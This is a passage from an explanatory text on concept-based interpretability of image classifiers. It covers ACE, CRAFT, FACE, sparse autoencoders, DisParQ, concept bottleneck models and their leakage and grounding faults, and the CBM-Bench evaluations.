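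For another network, the melanoma slides came from one collection and the other slides from a second, which differed in staining and scanning. Accuracy was again 100%. ACE found one significant concept, whose patches varied in cell shape and texture but all came from the same collection. The shared origin was hard to see from the patches, and the team confirmed it by listing each patch's source. The heatmaps mostly marked the lower edge of the image, which suggested a fault without showing what it was.

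The other two planted faults were gaps in the training data. The team halved the chance of drawing a tumour tile during training for one, and left out slides with a common type of healthy tissue for the other. The faulty networks relied mainly on concepts for healthy tissue, while networks without these faults relied mainly on concepts for cancer. This was suspicious because a pathologist diagnoses cancer from signs of cancer. But the charts of TCAV scores for the two faults looked alike, so ACE could show that something was wrong but not which fault was present.

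The team also left out one fault that a heatmap can reveal, a label that depends only on what is at the centre of the tile. ACE shows cropped segments without their position, so a user couldn't have noticed this fault.

Sauter and colleagues found some of the explanations unintuitive, particularly the charts, although they had expected concepts to be more intuitive than heatmaps, as earlier papers on everyday photographs had reported. Anyone can recognise stripes or a wheel, but two clusters of stained cells may differ only in the tissue around them, and a reader needs training to know whether that difference matters. Good results with ImageNet classes therefore may not carry over to medicine. The team also interpreted the concepts knowing which faults it had planted, and it didn't test whether pathologists without that knowledge would have found the faults.

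These results look much better for ACE than those from the factories, but Sauter and colleagues had changed the method. They kept the segments at their original size, because the size of a cell matters in diagnosis. They took activations from a later type of layer, after finding that the usual ones grouped segments by position in the image. They also trained their networks on tiles with random grey patches, so that grey padding no longer interfered. In addition, an algorithm that segments by colour can pick out a bright red square more easily than a pinhole in grey metal.

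Anyone can easily copy the first two changes, but the third works only for people who can train the network. A hospital that wanted to check a classifier it already used would first have to retrain it with grey patches, and the explanation would then describe the retrained network instead of the one the hospital had been using on its slides.

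## Concepts extracted from a network's activations

ACE puts each image segment in exactly one cluster, so a segment that shows a jersey and part of a ball can count as one or the other but not both. Later methods write a segment's activations as a sum of concepts, which can include a lot of "jersey" and a little "ball".

### Coefficients and a dictionary

Suppose we run a network on many pieces of images and record its activations at one layer in a table A, with one row per piece. The methods look for two other tables whose product is close to A:

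A ≈ ZD

Each row of the dictionary D is an entry, which is a list of activations. Each row of Z holds the coefficients for one piece, which are the amounts of each entry in that piece. For example, if the entries are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a piece with coefficients 2 and 1 has the activations 2(2, 0, 1) + 1(0, 3, 1) = (4, 3, 3).

An entry starts without a name. To find out what it stands for, people look at the pieces with the largest coefficients for it. If these all show wheels, they name the entry "wheel".

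*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE and its main successors as versions of one problem. They all minimise ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of the squared differences between the activations A and their reconstruction ZD, but they restrict Z and D differently. ACE's k-means allows a single 1 in each row of Z and sets the rest to 0, so each segment gets only one concept.

### Crops and non-negative amounts

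Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let a piece contain several concepts, but only in amounts of zero or more. Their method solves

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

where U holds the coefficients and Wᵀ is the dictionary. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Concepts can only add to each other, so no entry can cancel part of another. The method requires non-negative activations, which many networks produce anyway because they set negative values to zero.

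CRAFT extracts concepts from the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true labels, so the concepts also cover the network's errors. It uses rectangular crops, rather than segments, and enlarges them to fill the network's input. Many networks are trained on enlarged crops, so a crop is closer to their training data than a fragment framed in grey. Using crops avoids ACE's padding problem, but enlarging them still changes the scale of what they show.

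In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and the ski pants that people often wear to shovel snow, which suggests that the network mistook the spacesuit for ski pants.

CRAFT also changes two later steps of ACE. ACE's user has to choose one layer, and a late layer may have merged several patterns into one. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. CRAFT also replaces TCAV, which ignores the size of a concept's effect. It varies the coefficients at random and measures the share of the variation in the output that involves each concept, called the total Sobol index. For example, if the output is 3a + b, where a and b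 are the coefficients of two concepts, TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1.0. If a and b vary independently over the same range, their total Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1.

Fel, Picard and colleagues tested CRAFT with Colin and colleagues' procedure, in which people learn to predict a classifier's answers. CRAFT helped significantly in two of the three tasks.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* tests factorised concepts on the network instead of on people. It weights the activations by their attribution for a class, then factorises them into six concepts. For each concept, it finds the best-matching crop among images the network did not assign to the class, then stacks the six crops into one image. For "basketball", the crops came from images the network had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball (twice), wooden spoon and rugby ball, and the network classified the stacked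 image as a basketball.

This worked for 710 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and for 300 with concepts from an earlier layer. The lower figure may be more informative. After the last convolutional layer, the network only averages the activations and computes a weighted sum, so crops that match directions supporting the class should score well almost automatically. The test also exposed a bad explanation for "Alaskan malamute". Its six concepts looked like those for "Siberian husky", and the network gave their stacked image a probability of only 0.14 for malamute, but 0.37 for Eskimo dog.

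### Keeping the prediction

A reconstruction can be close to the original activations and still change the prediction. Suppose a network has two activations and predicts "train" rather than "bus" when 8a₂ − 0.3a₁ is positive. The activations (10, 0.5) give 4 − 3 = 1, which means "train" with a probability of 73%. The reconstruction (10, 0.2) is off by only 0.3 but gives −1.4, which means "bus". The reconstruction (9, 0.5) is off by 1.0 but gives 1.3, which still means "train". Minimising the squared error favours the first reconstruction, even though it changes the prediction.

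Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found this in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions, and ran the rest of the network. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct. FACE adds a second term to the factorisation:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets the weight of the divergence relative to the squared error. CRAFT and ACE both form their concepts without checking what the network does with them, and the new term addresses this fault.

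FACE kept all the predictions correct in that test. In the larger comparison, the average divergence on ImageNet fell from 0.240 with CRAFT to 0.220 with FACE for the ResNet-34, and from 0.400 to 0.221 for a smaller network, MobileNetV2. FACE guarantees that the class probabilities change by at most √(2 KL) in total. At a divergence of 0.22, this limit is 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could still move from one class to another.

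Bhusal and colleagues also removed the most important concepts first and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT scored 0.752, where higher is better. FACE had an advantage because it builds its concepts to preserve the predictions that this test uses. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take the facial features to be what the network relies on, but they did not test whether people can interpret FACE's concepts.

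### Concepts with more than one dimension

Both methods still describe each concept by a single direction. In MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues allow a concept to be a whole subspace, such as a plane, so one concept can include several variations of a pattern. This might have kept wavy, calm and shiny sea, which ACE separated, in one concept.

MCD runs the network on complete photographs and takes the list of activations at each position of a late layer, so it doesn't need ACE's segmentation, padding and resizing. It then tries to write each list as a combination of as few other lists as possible. A list that lies in a plane can be rebuilt from two others in the same plane, so lists that can be rebuilt from one another probably belong to the same concept. MCD groups these lists and uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in each group.

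Any new list of activations φ then splits into one part per concept, plus a remainder that no concept covers. If the rest of the network only averages and computes a weighted sum, the raw score splits in the same way:

w · φ = w · φ¹ + w · φ² + … + w · φʳᵉˢᵗ

If the jersey part contributes 5, the ball part 3 and the remainder 0.5, the raw score is 8.5 plus the network's constant. TCAV can't break down a score this way. But this breakdown requires a person to name a whole plane of patterns, and the sum is exact only at the end of the network.

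### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder solves the same reconstruction problem with a small neural network:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖², where Z = σ(AW + b) and each row of Z has at most K non-zero numbers

The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. The common TopK version keeps the K largest, while other versions add a penalty on large coefficients. Since the autoencoder trains like any other network, it can handle very large datasets, and its dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has activations.

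ACE's filter can delete a rare pattern, such as a copyright mark on a few horse photographs. An autoencoder can learn one dictionary for the whole dataset, and the same entry can appear in several classes. The dictionary can have thousands of entries, which leaves room for rare patterns. It may still lack an entry for the copyright mark, because missing a rare pattern adds little to the total error.

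Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with older factorisation methods on four large vision networks. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately for a given number of non-zero coefficients.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

An accurate reconstruction does not settle which concepts are the right ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for stripes and one for the colour orange, and a crop produces (2, 1). Then

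(2, 1) = 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) = 1.5(1, 1) + 0.5(1, −1)

Both sums are exact. With the first dictionary, the crop contains two units of "striped" and one of "orange". With the second, it contains 1.5 units of "striped and orange" and 0.5 of "striped but not orange".

More crops would not help us choose between them. For any invertible matrix M, ZD = (ZM)(M⁻¹D), so we can mix the dictionary's entries and adjust the coefficients to give the same product, as with the columns of the house-price model. FACE's extra term doesn't help either, because it depends only on the product of the two tables, so we need some other restriction.

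| Restriction | Effect in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No negative numbers | Excludes (1, −1), and leaves only "striped" and "orange" if some crops are purely one and some purely the other | Needs such pure examples, and non-negative activations |
| Entries at right angles | Allows both dictionaries; also ranking the entries by variance usually leaves one | Real concepts need not be at right angles |
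| Few non-zero coefficients | A tie for this crop, but favours "striped" and "orange" if most crops have only one of them | Merges patterns that always occur together |
| Entries are averages of real activations | Excludes (1, −1) if no real activation is negative | Can't isolate a pattern that never occurs alone |

Sparsity can leave concepts that always occur together merged in one entry. If every orange crop is a tiger, all the activations are multiples of (2, 1) and a single entry reconstructs them perfectly, so training does not lead the autoencoder to separate the stripes from the colour.

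The last row of the table shows the archetypal autoencoder, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed. It keeps each dictionary entry within the range of the data, which narrows the choice of dictionary but does not always leave only one. Their relaxed version lets entries move slightly outside this range and reconstructs the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

MCD's split of an activation vector into concepts is unique only if the concept subspaces are fixed and meet a stronger condition than the paper states. Vielhaben and colleagues require that no two subspaces overlap. The lines through (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet this requirement, but (2, 1) can be split into either 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) or (1, 0) + (1, 1). For the split to be unique, no nonzero vector in one subspace can be a sum of vectors from the others.

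Each restriction assumes something about what concepts are like. This assumption yields a unique answer, but the network may organise its activations differently.

### Repeated training and random dictionaries

One way to test a dictionary is to retrain it and compare the results. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible, then averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, a widely used vision network trained without labels, the average was about 0.5. The second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to the closest entry in another.

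They interpret 0.5 as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had turned by 60 degrees and no concept had survived intact. Either way, retraining the autoencoder would give a different list of concepts for the same network. Archetypal autoencoders were about as stable as the older factorisations. However, stability is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful, since a method that always returned the same useless dictionary would score a perfect 1.

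Another test is to score a meaningless dictionary. A common automatic method has a language model describe the inputs that activate an entry, then checks how well the description predicts which other inputs activate it. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, warn that random dictionaries can score about as well as trained ones. For this they cite a study by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, whose title describes a different control, in which the autoencoder learns from the activations of an untrained network. A good score in that case shows that an entry can be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

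Rocchi and colleagues ran the random-dictionary control themselves, with another kind of score. They trained a model on concepts that people had labelled, and checked how well an autoencoder's entries matched those concepts. For DINOv2, the results were:

| Images | Autoencoder | Coverage | Predicts the labelled concepts (R²) | Agrees on the strongest concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
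| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Birds | Random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

Coverage measures how much of each labelled concept's direction we can rebuild by adding up entries. Random entries point in many different directions, so some combination of them comes close to almost any direction, and the random autoencoder easily scores highest. Coverage is therefore a poor reason to prefer one kind of autoencoder to another, although Rocchi and colleagues partly rely on it to rank autoencoders.

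The trained autoencoder does better in the other two columns, by a wide margin on ImageNet but a small one on birds. A random dictionary still preserves most of the information in the activations, and a linear model can recover the labelled concepts from it even if no single entry stands for "red wing". An R² of 0.86 is therefore not strong evidence of meaningful concepts, since random entries reach 0.77.

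### DisParQ

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) returns to ACE's rule of one concept per place, but applies it to activations. It learns 1,024 concepts from DINOv2's activations without labels or text. For each image, it selects at most 16 concepts and assigns every position to exactly one of those.

DisParQ also gives each concept in an image an attribute, a code for how this example differs from the typical one. For instance, a wheel can have spokes or a hubcap. A decoder is then trained to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole image from the concepts, their positions and the attributes. Training minimises 1 minus the cosine similarity between the decoder's output and the real summary. The decoder doesn't reconstruct the activations at each position.

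A linear classifier that used the decoder's output got 83.2% of ImageNet images right, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself. Removing the attributes lowered classification accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, so a list of the parts alone leaves out much of what the classifier uses.

Pardyl and colleagues compared DisParQ with three sparse autoencoders on photographs in which people had outlined the parts of objects. These are the results in percent:

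| Method | Concept stays within one part | Concept marks the same part in every image | Closest match in other images is the same part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 20.6 | 9.8 | 58.3 |
| PatchSAE | 24.7 | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| MSAE | 18.0 | 8.1 | 41.2 |
| DisParQ | 36.4 | 16.3 | 79.7 |

These are among the least favourable results for sparse autoencoders in vision, but the comparison favours DisParQ. An entry for "striped" or "red" would spread over several parts and score badly, however useful it was. PatchSAE and MSAE could also keep only their 16 strongest entries per image. DisParQ itself scores only 16.3% for marking the same part in every image, so even the best method here falls well short of a dictionary of named parts.

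In a user study, 120 people looked at examples of a concept and picked which of four regions in a new image matched it. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net, which learns typical image patches, and 53% with CFM, a concept dictionary. Guessing would give 25%. They also rated DisParQ's concepts as significantly more consistent. The study didn't include the three autoencoders in the table. CFM's dictionary was built on a different network, so its lower score may not be due to the dictionary alone.

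Picking the right region is a better test than spotting the odd one out among ACE's segments, because people have to apply the concept to an image they haven't seen. But they could succeed without being able to name the concept, and the study didn't ask them to predict a classifier's answers.

### Names for discovered concepts

Looking at examples for thousands of entries is slow, so researchers often name the entries automatically by comparing each one with a list of labels and choosing the best match. This method gives every entry a name, even when none of the labels fits.

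Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) use two versions of this procedure in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* to split a broad, human-labelled concept, such as "contains vegetables", into narrower ones like "contains onions". In an appendix, they do this by clustering, then compare each cluster with a bank of known concepts. They score each comparison by ROC-AUC, the chance that an image with the known concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They name each cluster after the highest-scoring concept and note that this gives every cluster an interpretation.

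Suppose a cluster of dimly lit kitchens scores 0.52 for onions, 0.55 for carrots and 0.49 for potatoes. The procedure names it "contains carrots" because that score is the highest. A longer list of labels worsens the problem, since the highest of many chance scores is higher than the highest of three.

The main method finds narrower concepts with a sparse autoencoder and accepts a match only if the score is above 0.7. Hill and colleagues leave unmatched concepts out of the evaluation, so the average scores, between 0.85 and 0.93 on five datasets, describe only the concepts that were matched to a name. As a control, they tested a model with the same structure that had never received the discovered concepts as labels. After the same kind of matching, it scored between 0.73 and 0.88. The discovered concepts scored higher on every dataset, but the 0.85 on birds is less impressive given that the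 control reached 0.81.

For ImageNet, Hill and colleagues had no bank of known concepts, so they named the entries with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They then asked 20 people whether images assigned to an entry showed what the entry's name described. People answered yes for 54.8% of the images, no for 38.7% and "not sure" for the rest. For images chosen at random from the whole dataset, they answered yes 0.9% of the time.

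The names are clearly better than chance, but they would mislead a reader who trusted them on more than a third of the images. The control is also easy to beat, since a random ImageNet picture rarely shows any given thing. For an entry under "dog" named "spaniel", other pictures of dogs would be a harder control and would show whether the entry was about spaniels or dogs in general.

A method that names concepts should be able to leave some of them unnamed. It could do this by matching random directions to the same list of labels and accepting a concept's name only if it scores well above the random directions' matches.

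### Activations that describe another part of the image

Even people who look at the examples themselves can give an entry the wrong name. Naming it "wing" because its strongest positions all fall on birds' wings assumes that the activations at a position describe that part of the image.

In May 2026, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues tested the assumption on vision transformers in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Metonymy means referring to something by the name of a related thing, such as "the crown" for a monarchy. Vision transformers repeatedly exchange information between positions, so the activations on the wing could also describe the head.

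They divided each object into parts and trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of the head, from the activations of one part at a time. They then subtracted the average precision for the wrong parts from that for the right part. If activations were local, the difference should be large. But it could be small even then, because birds with red heads may tend to have red wings. They therefore repeated the test after blocking all exchange between parts inside the network, so that each part's activations depended only on its own pixels.

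| Network | Birds, normal | Birds, exchange blocked | Faces, normal | Faces, exchange blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

For faces, the right part normally has almost no advantage over the wrong ones, but blocking the exchange of information between parts makes the advantage about seven to fifteen times as large. This shows that the information had spread across the whole face. For birds, the advantage stays small even when information cannot spread, so much of the wrong parts' success probably comes from real correlations between the colours of different parts.

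Aniraj and colleagues also examined chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. With RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the outlined area in 53% of cases on average. Blocking the exchange raised this average to 62%, and raised the figure for a collapsed lung from 40% to 90%. Any overlap counted, so these figures may overstate how closely the parts matched the outlines.

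The experiments show that the activations contain information about other parts, but not that this affects every concept built from them. Still, a dictionary that accurately reconstructs the activations at a wing must also reconstruct some of their information about the head. The entry that people call "wing" might then respond to wings on birds with red heads, and a map of where it is active would look the same either way. DisParQ computes its attributes by averaging DINOv2's activations over a region, so a wheel's attribute could include information about the rest of the car. Changing the colour of the car but not the wheel would test this.

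CRAFT runs the network on crops and ACE runs it on segments, so an activation can only come from the part of the image the reader is shown. MCD and patch-based autoencoders run the network on whole photographs. This avoids the artificial fragments that distorted ACE's concepts, but an activation may then come from outside the part the reader is looking at.

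## Features named by people or by language models

Some methods discover concepts first and name them afterward, if at all. Others start with a list of names, such as "crest" or "long beak", and make the model describe each image in those terms. Readers then know what each feature is supposed to mean, but the feature may not match its name.

### Cardinals, tanagers and kingfishers

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) presents the standard version of this approach. A neural network g turns an image x into one score for each named concept, and a second function f turns those scores into an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Because f never receives the image, its answer depends on the image only through the concept scores.

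Suppose the concepts are red wings, a crest and a long beak, each scored from 0 to 1, and f is linear. In a photograph of a cardinal, a branch behind the head obscures the crest, and g scores the concepts 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows f's weights and the results.

| Species | Red wings | Crest | Long beak | Constant | Total | Total if crest is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
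| Summer tanager | 3 | −3 | −2 | 3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Kingfisher | −3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.7 |

The model answers "summer tanager". A birdwatcher who can see the crest raises the crest score from 0.3 to 1 and runs f again, and the answer becomes "cardinal". Researchers call this an intervention. It also provides a readable counterfactual, that the model would have answered correctly if it had detected the crest.

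Training requires images with labels for both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concepts. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's output, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

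With a small λ, g can distort the concept scores if that improves the answer.

They tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. Models trained independently identified the species correctly 76.0% of the time, those trained sequentially 75.7% and those trained jointly 80.1%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. All three predicted about 97% of the concepts correctly. On X-rays of arthritic knees, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network.

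Correcting just two X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades on a four-grade scale. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist would do. Replacing the concept scores with the true concepts made one joint model with a small λ slightly worse. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that carefully choosing which concepts to correct first could cut the error to less than a tenth of what the usual procedure left after the same number of corrections.

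### Scoring a photograph against phrases

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. For the bird dataset, people judged 312 attributes in every photograph, about 3.7 million judgements in total. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, can replace these human judgements. CLIP turns each image and each phrase into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between a photograph's list and a phrase's list can serve as a concept score. For example, if a photograph has the list (0.6, 0.8), "red wings" has (0.8, 0.6) and "long beak" has (1, 0), the photograph scores 0.96 for "red wings" and 0.60 for "long beak".

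In the label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), a language model receives the names of the classes and proposes concepts for them. CLIP then scores each image against the proposals, and a linear classifier learns to predict the class from the scores. The method needs no human concept labels, as long as the classes are known in advance.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, June 2026) removes that requirement too. It trains a vision-language model, in rounds of four steps, to propose useful phrases from unlabelled images.

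1. The model writes several different descriptions of each image.
2. CLIP scores each description by how well it picks out its own image from a batch of 1,300.
3. The software pairs descriptions of the same image that have very different scores.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the better description in each pair.

The score in step 2 is the logarithm of the image's share of the description's total match with the batch:

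R = log( exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ) )

Here s is the description's similarity to its own image, s′ is its similarity to each image in the batch in turn, and τ is a constant. A phrase like "a photograph", which fits every image equally well, scores log(1/1,300) = −7.2. A description whose own image accounts for 80% of the total scores log 0.8 = −0.2.

After ten rounds, the team collected the phrases into a fixed list, represented each image by its similarity to each phrase, and trained a linear classifier on those similarities. The classifier identified the bird species correctly in 85.1% of images, compared with 74.8% using phrases from the untrained model and 82.1% for the best of four rival methods. Over eight datasets, it beat the best rival by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Ten volunteers also compared the new phrases for 39 images with the untrained model's phrases, and preferred the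 new ones 96% of the time.

The phrases also exposed a shortcut in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured stickers often appear beside harmless lesions. The model generated phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being told about stickers. Xiang and colleagues used them to find and remove the affected training images, though they needed some sticker labels to choose which phrases to filter on. Before the images were removed, adding a sticker changed the classifier's answer for 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had recognised. After retraining, the figure was still 59.9%.

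The volunteers' preferences show that the phrases describe the images well, but not that the classifier uses the phrases as a reader would. The similarity CLIP computes between a photograph and "orange circular marker" is a precise number that may depend on much else in the photograph, and the classifier can use all of that information.

### Traits with no way back to pixels

Named features can also explain a model that was never trained to use them, but LIME and Shapley values require changing a feature and running the model again. This is harder with named features than with superpixels, which software can turn back into an image, because it can't easily turn "the same face, not smiling" into a photograph. Latent SHAP avoids this problem because it needs only a one-way translation from pixels to traits. Bitton and colleagues applied it to a classifier of attractive faces, using a second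 neural network to predict 39 traits from each photograph.

1. The method mixes pixels from the photograph with pixels from a set of background photographs. It runs both networks on each mixture, which gives a table of trait lists with attractiveness scores.
2. It writes down the trait lists it needs for the explanation, such as the original face's traits with the value for "smiling" taken from a background face.
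3. It estimates the score for each of these lists by averaging the scores in the table, with more weight on rows with similar traits.
4. It fits a linear surrogate to the estimates, using the same weights as KernelSHAP.

For example, if the two closest rows have scores of 0.5 and 0.7 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimated score without the smile is 0.55, though the classifier is never run on such a face.

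This works only if images with similar traits get similar scores. Suppose the classifier responds to soft lighting, which isn't one of the 39 traits, and the smiling people in the table happen to be softly lit. The explanation then attributes the effect of the lighting to smiling. The mixtures of pixels from different faces are also unlike any real photograph, so the scores in the table may be odd.

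In a simulation with eight features and 200 background examples, the explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the known correct ones. Moderate noise in the translation lowered the similarity to between 0.78 and 0.90. The correct explanations were not known for the faces, and the results depended on the settings. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important trait with 50 background examples but was not in the top nine with 150.

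### A red wing that scores 0.7

Floor area in the house-price model came from measuring the house, but a score for "smiling" or "long beak" comes from another model, and its name is only what that model's developers wanted it to measure. Even a score that agrees perfectly with the labels can also contain information about something other than the named feature.

Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, red wings, and must distinguish cardinals from summer tanagers. Both have red wings, so the true concept value is 1 for every bird, and with equal numbers of each species, f will be right half the time. But joint training might lead g to output 0.9 for cardinals and 0.7 for tanagers. Both scores count as "present", so the concept accuracy is 100%, and f can classify every bird correctly by predicting "cardinal" when the score is above 0.8.

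This is leakage: a score carries information that its name doesn't cover. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures it as the information the score gives about the answer minus the information the true concept gives. Here, the score gives one bit and the true concept gives none, so the leakage is one bit. Leakage can also make a correction harmful. If a birdwatcher sees that a tanager's wings are plainly red and raises the score from 0.7 to 1, the answer changes from right to wrong.

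Real models do this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-rays using one concept at a time. For one concept, predicting the severity from the true value gave a typical error of 0.80. A jointly trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 it had with all ten. Independent training gave 0.79, close to the 0.80 expected if the score conveys only the concept.

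Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the answer. Models with unrounded scores still classified accurately, while models with rounded scores fell to about 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. LF-CBM doesn't round its scores, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that it leaks strongly.

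### Beaks that nobody can see

A score can also match its label while depending on the wrong part of the image, a fault known as weak grounding. The bird labels make this more likely because Koh and colleagues, to reduce errors in the original labels, gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most cardinals in the dataset are labeled as having a visible crest, so is a cardinal photographed from below, even if its crest is hidden.

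*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these species-level labels with what people had recorded for each photograph and found that the two agreed only about 82% of the time. A model that reported only what was visible would therefore score about 82%, well below the 97% that bottleneck models achieve. A model that recognised the species and looked up its usual concepts would score 100%, even if it detected none of those concepts in the photograph.

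They also trained classifiers on the concepts recorded for each photograph, and the best identified only 37.5% of the species correctly, while widely used bottleneck models get more than 70%. Some of the gap comes from mistakes in the records, since only one person labelled each photograph, and from visible details that yes-or-no labels can't capture. But when the team restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy of a classifier predicting species from the network's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Most of the extra information therefore came from outside the patch that a concept should depend on.

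Earlier evidence came from heatmaps, in which Margeloiu and colleagues found that the score for "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports models that predicted beak length without needing the beak to be visible. Heatmaps are uncertain evidence, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge, so covering the part is a better test. Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. The scores barely changed when they hid the relevant part.

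Small patches don't guarantee good grounding either. With the majority-vote labels, the patch-based model used the bird's head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. If the head identifies the species, the model can also use it to predict the colour of the tail.

### CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, November 2026), a set of tests, measured these faults in six models with human-labelled concepts. AR-CBM and two versions of SCBM pass only 0s and 1s to f, while the standard model, CEM and MCBM pass more detailed numbers. MCBM adds noise to its scores during training.

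One test used synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute had been replaced by another, such as a different wing colour. A well-grounded model should report the new attribute and stop reporting the old one. Another test computed a Grad-CAM heatmap for each concept and measured how much of the highlighting fell inside the area people had marked. These are the results for birds, in percent:

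| Model | Species correct | Concepts correct | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Highlighting in the marked area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70 | 95 | 28 | 39 | 28 |
| CEM | 73 | 96 | 33 | 48 | 40 |
| MCBM | 74 | 72 | 33 | 41 | 26 |
| AR-CBM | 72 | 96 | 34 | 50 | 38 |
| SCBM, amortised | 73 | 96 | 34 | 48 | 37 |
| SCBM, global | 73 | 96 | 31 | 49 | 34 |

An ordinary network got 73% of the species right, so most of these models look excellent by the usual measures. But on the edited birds, they all predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. Alshami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models memorise the typical concepts of each species, which seems likely because the rest of the edited bird still looks like its species. MCBM had the highest species accuracy and by far the lowest concept accuracy, so a model can identify species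 well without identifying their concepts well.

The heatmap scores are less reliable because they depend on the heatmap method. Grad-CAM's ranking of the six models on birds is unrelated to the ranking from another common method. Even so, only 6% to 7% of the highlighting was in the right place on Pascal-Part, a dataset with 89 labelled parts of objects such as animals and vehicles. The average part covers about 5% of the image, so a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would do nearly as well.

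The benchmark also shows that a classifier can do poorly when important concepts are missing. PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body". These concepts can't distinguish one four-legged animal from another, and a classifier given the true concepts got only about 12% of the classes right.

| Model | Classes correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
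| AR-CBM | 9% | 98% |
| SCBM, both versions | 10% | 98% |
| Standard | 71% | 99% |
| CEM | 75% | 98% |
| MCBM | 72% | 98% |
| Ordinary network | 77% | – |

The models that pass only 0s and 1s had almost no leakage, and they failed at the task. The other three did nearly as well as the ordinary network, so most of their accuracy must come from information that the 40 names don't cover. A reader who saw "quadruped head: yes" and "quadruped tail: yes" beside the correct breed of dog couldn't tell that the model had used this other information.

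Alshami and colleagues also tested five models that discover their concepts without labels. The areas highlighted for one concept often looked different from image to image. On a set of 5,000 everyday photographs, between 33% and 65% of the concepts had examples that fell into visually separate groups, so one name would probably not fit them all.

### What the repairs cost

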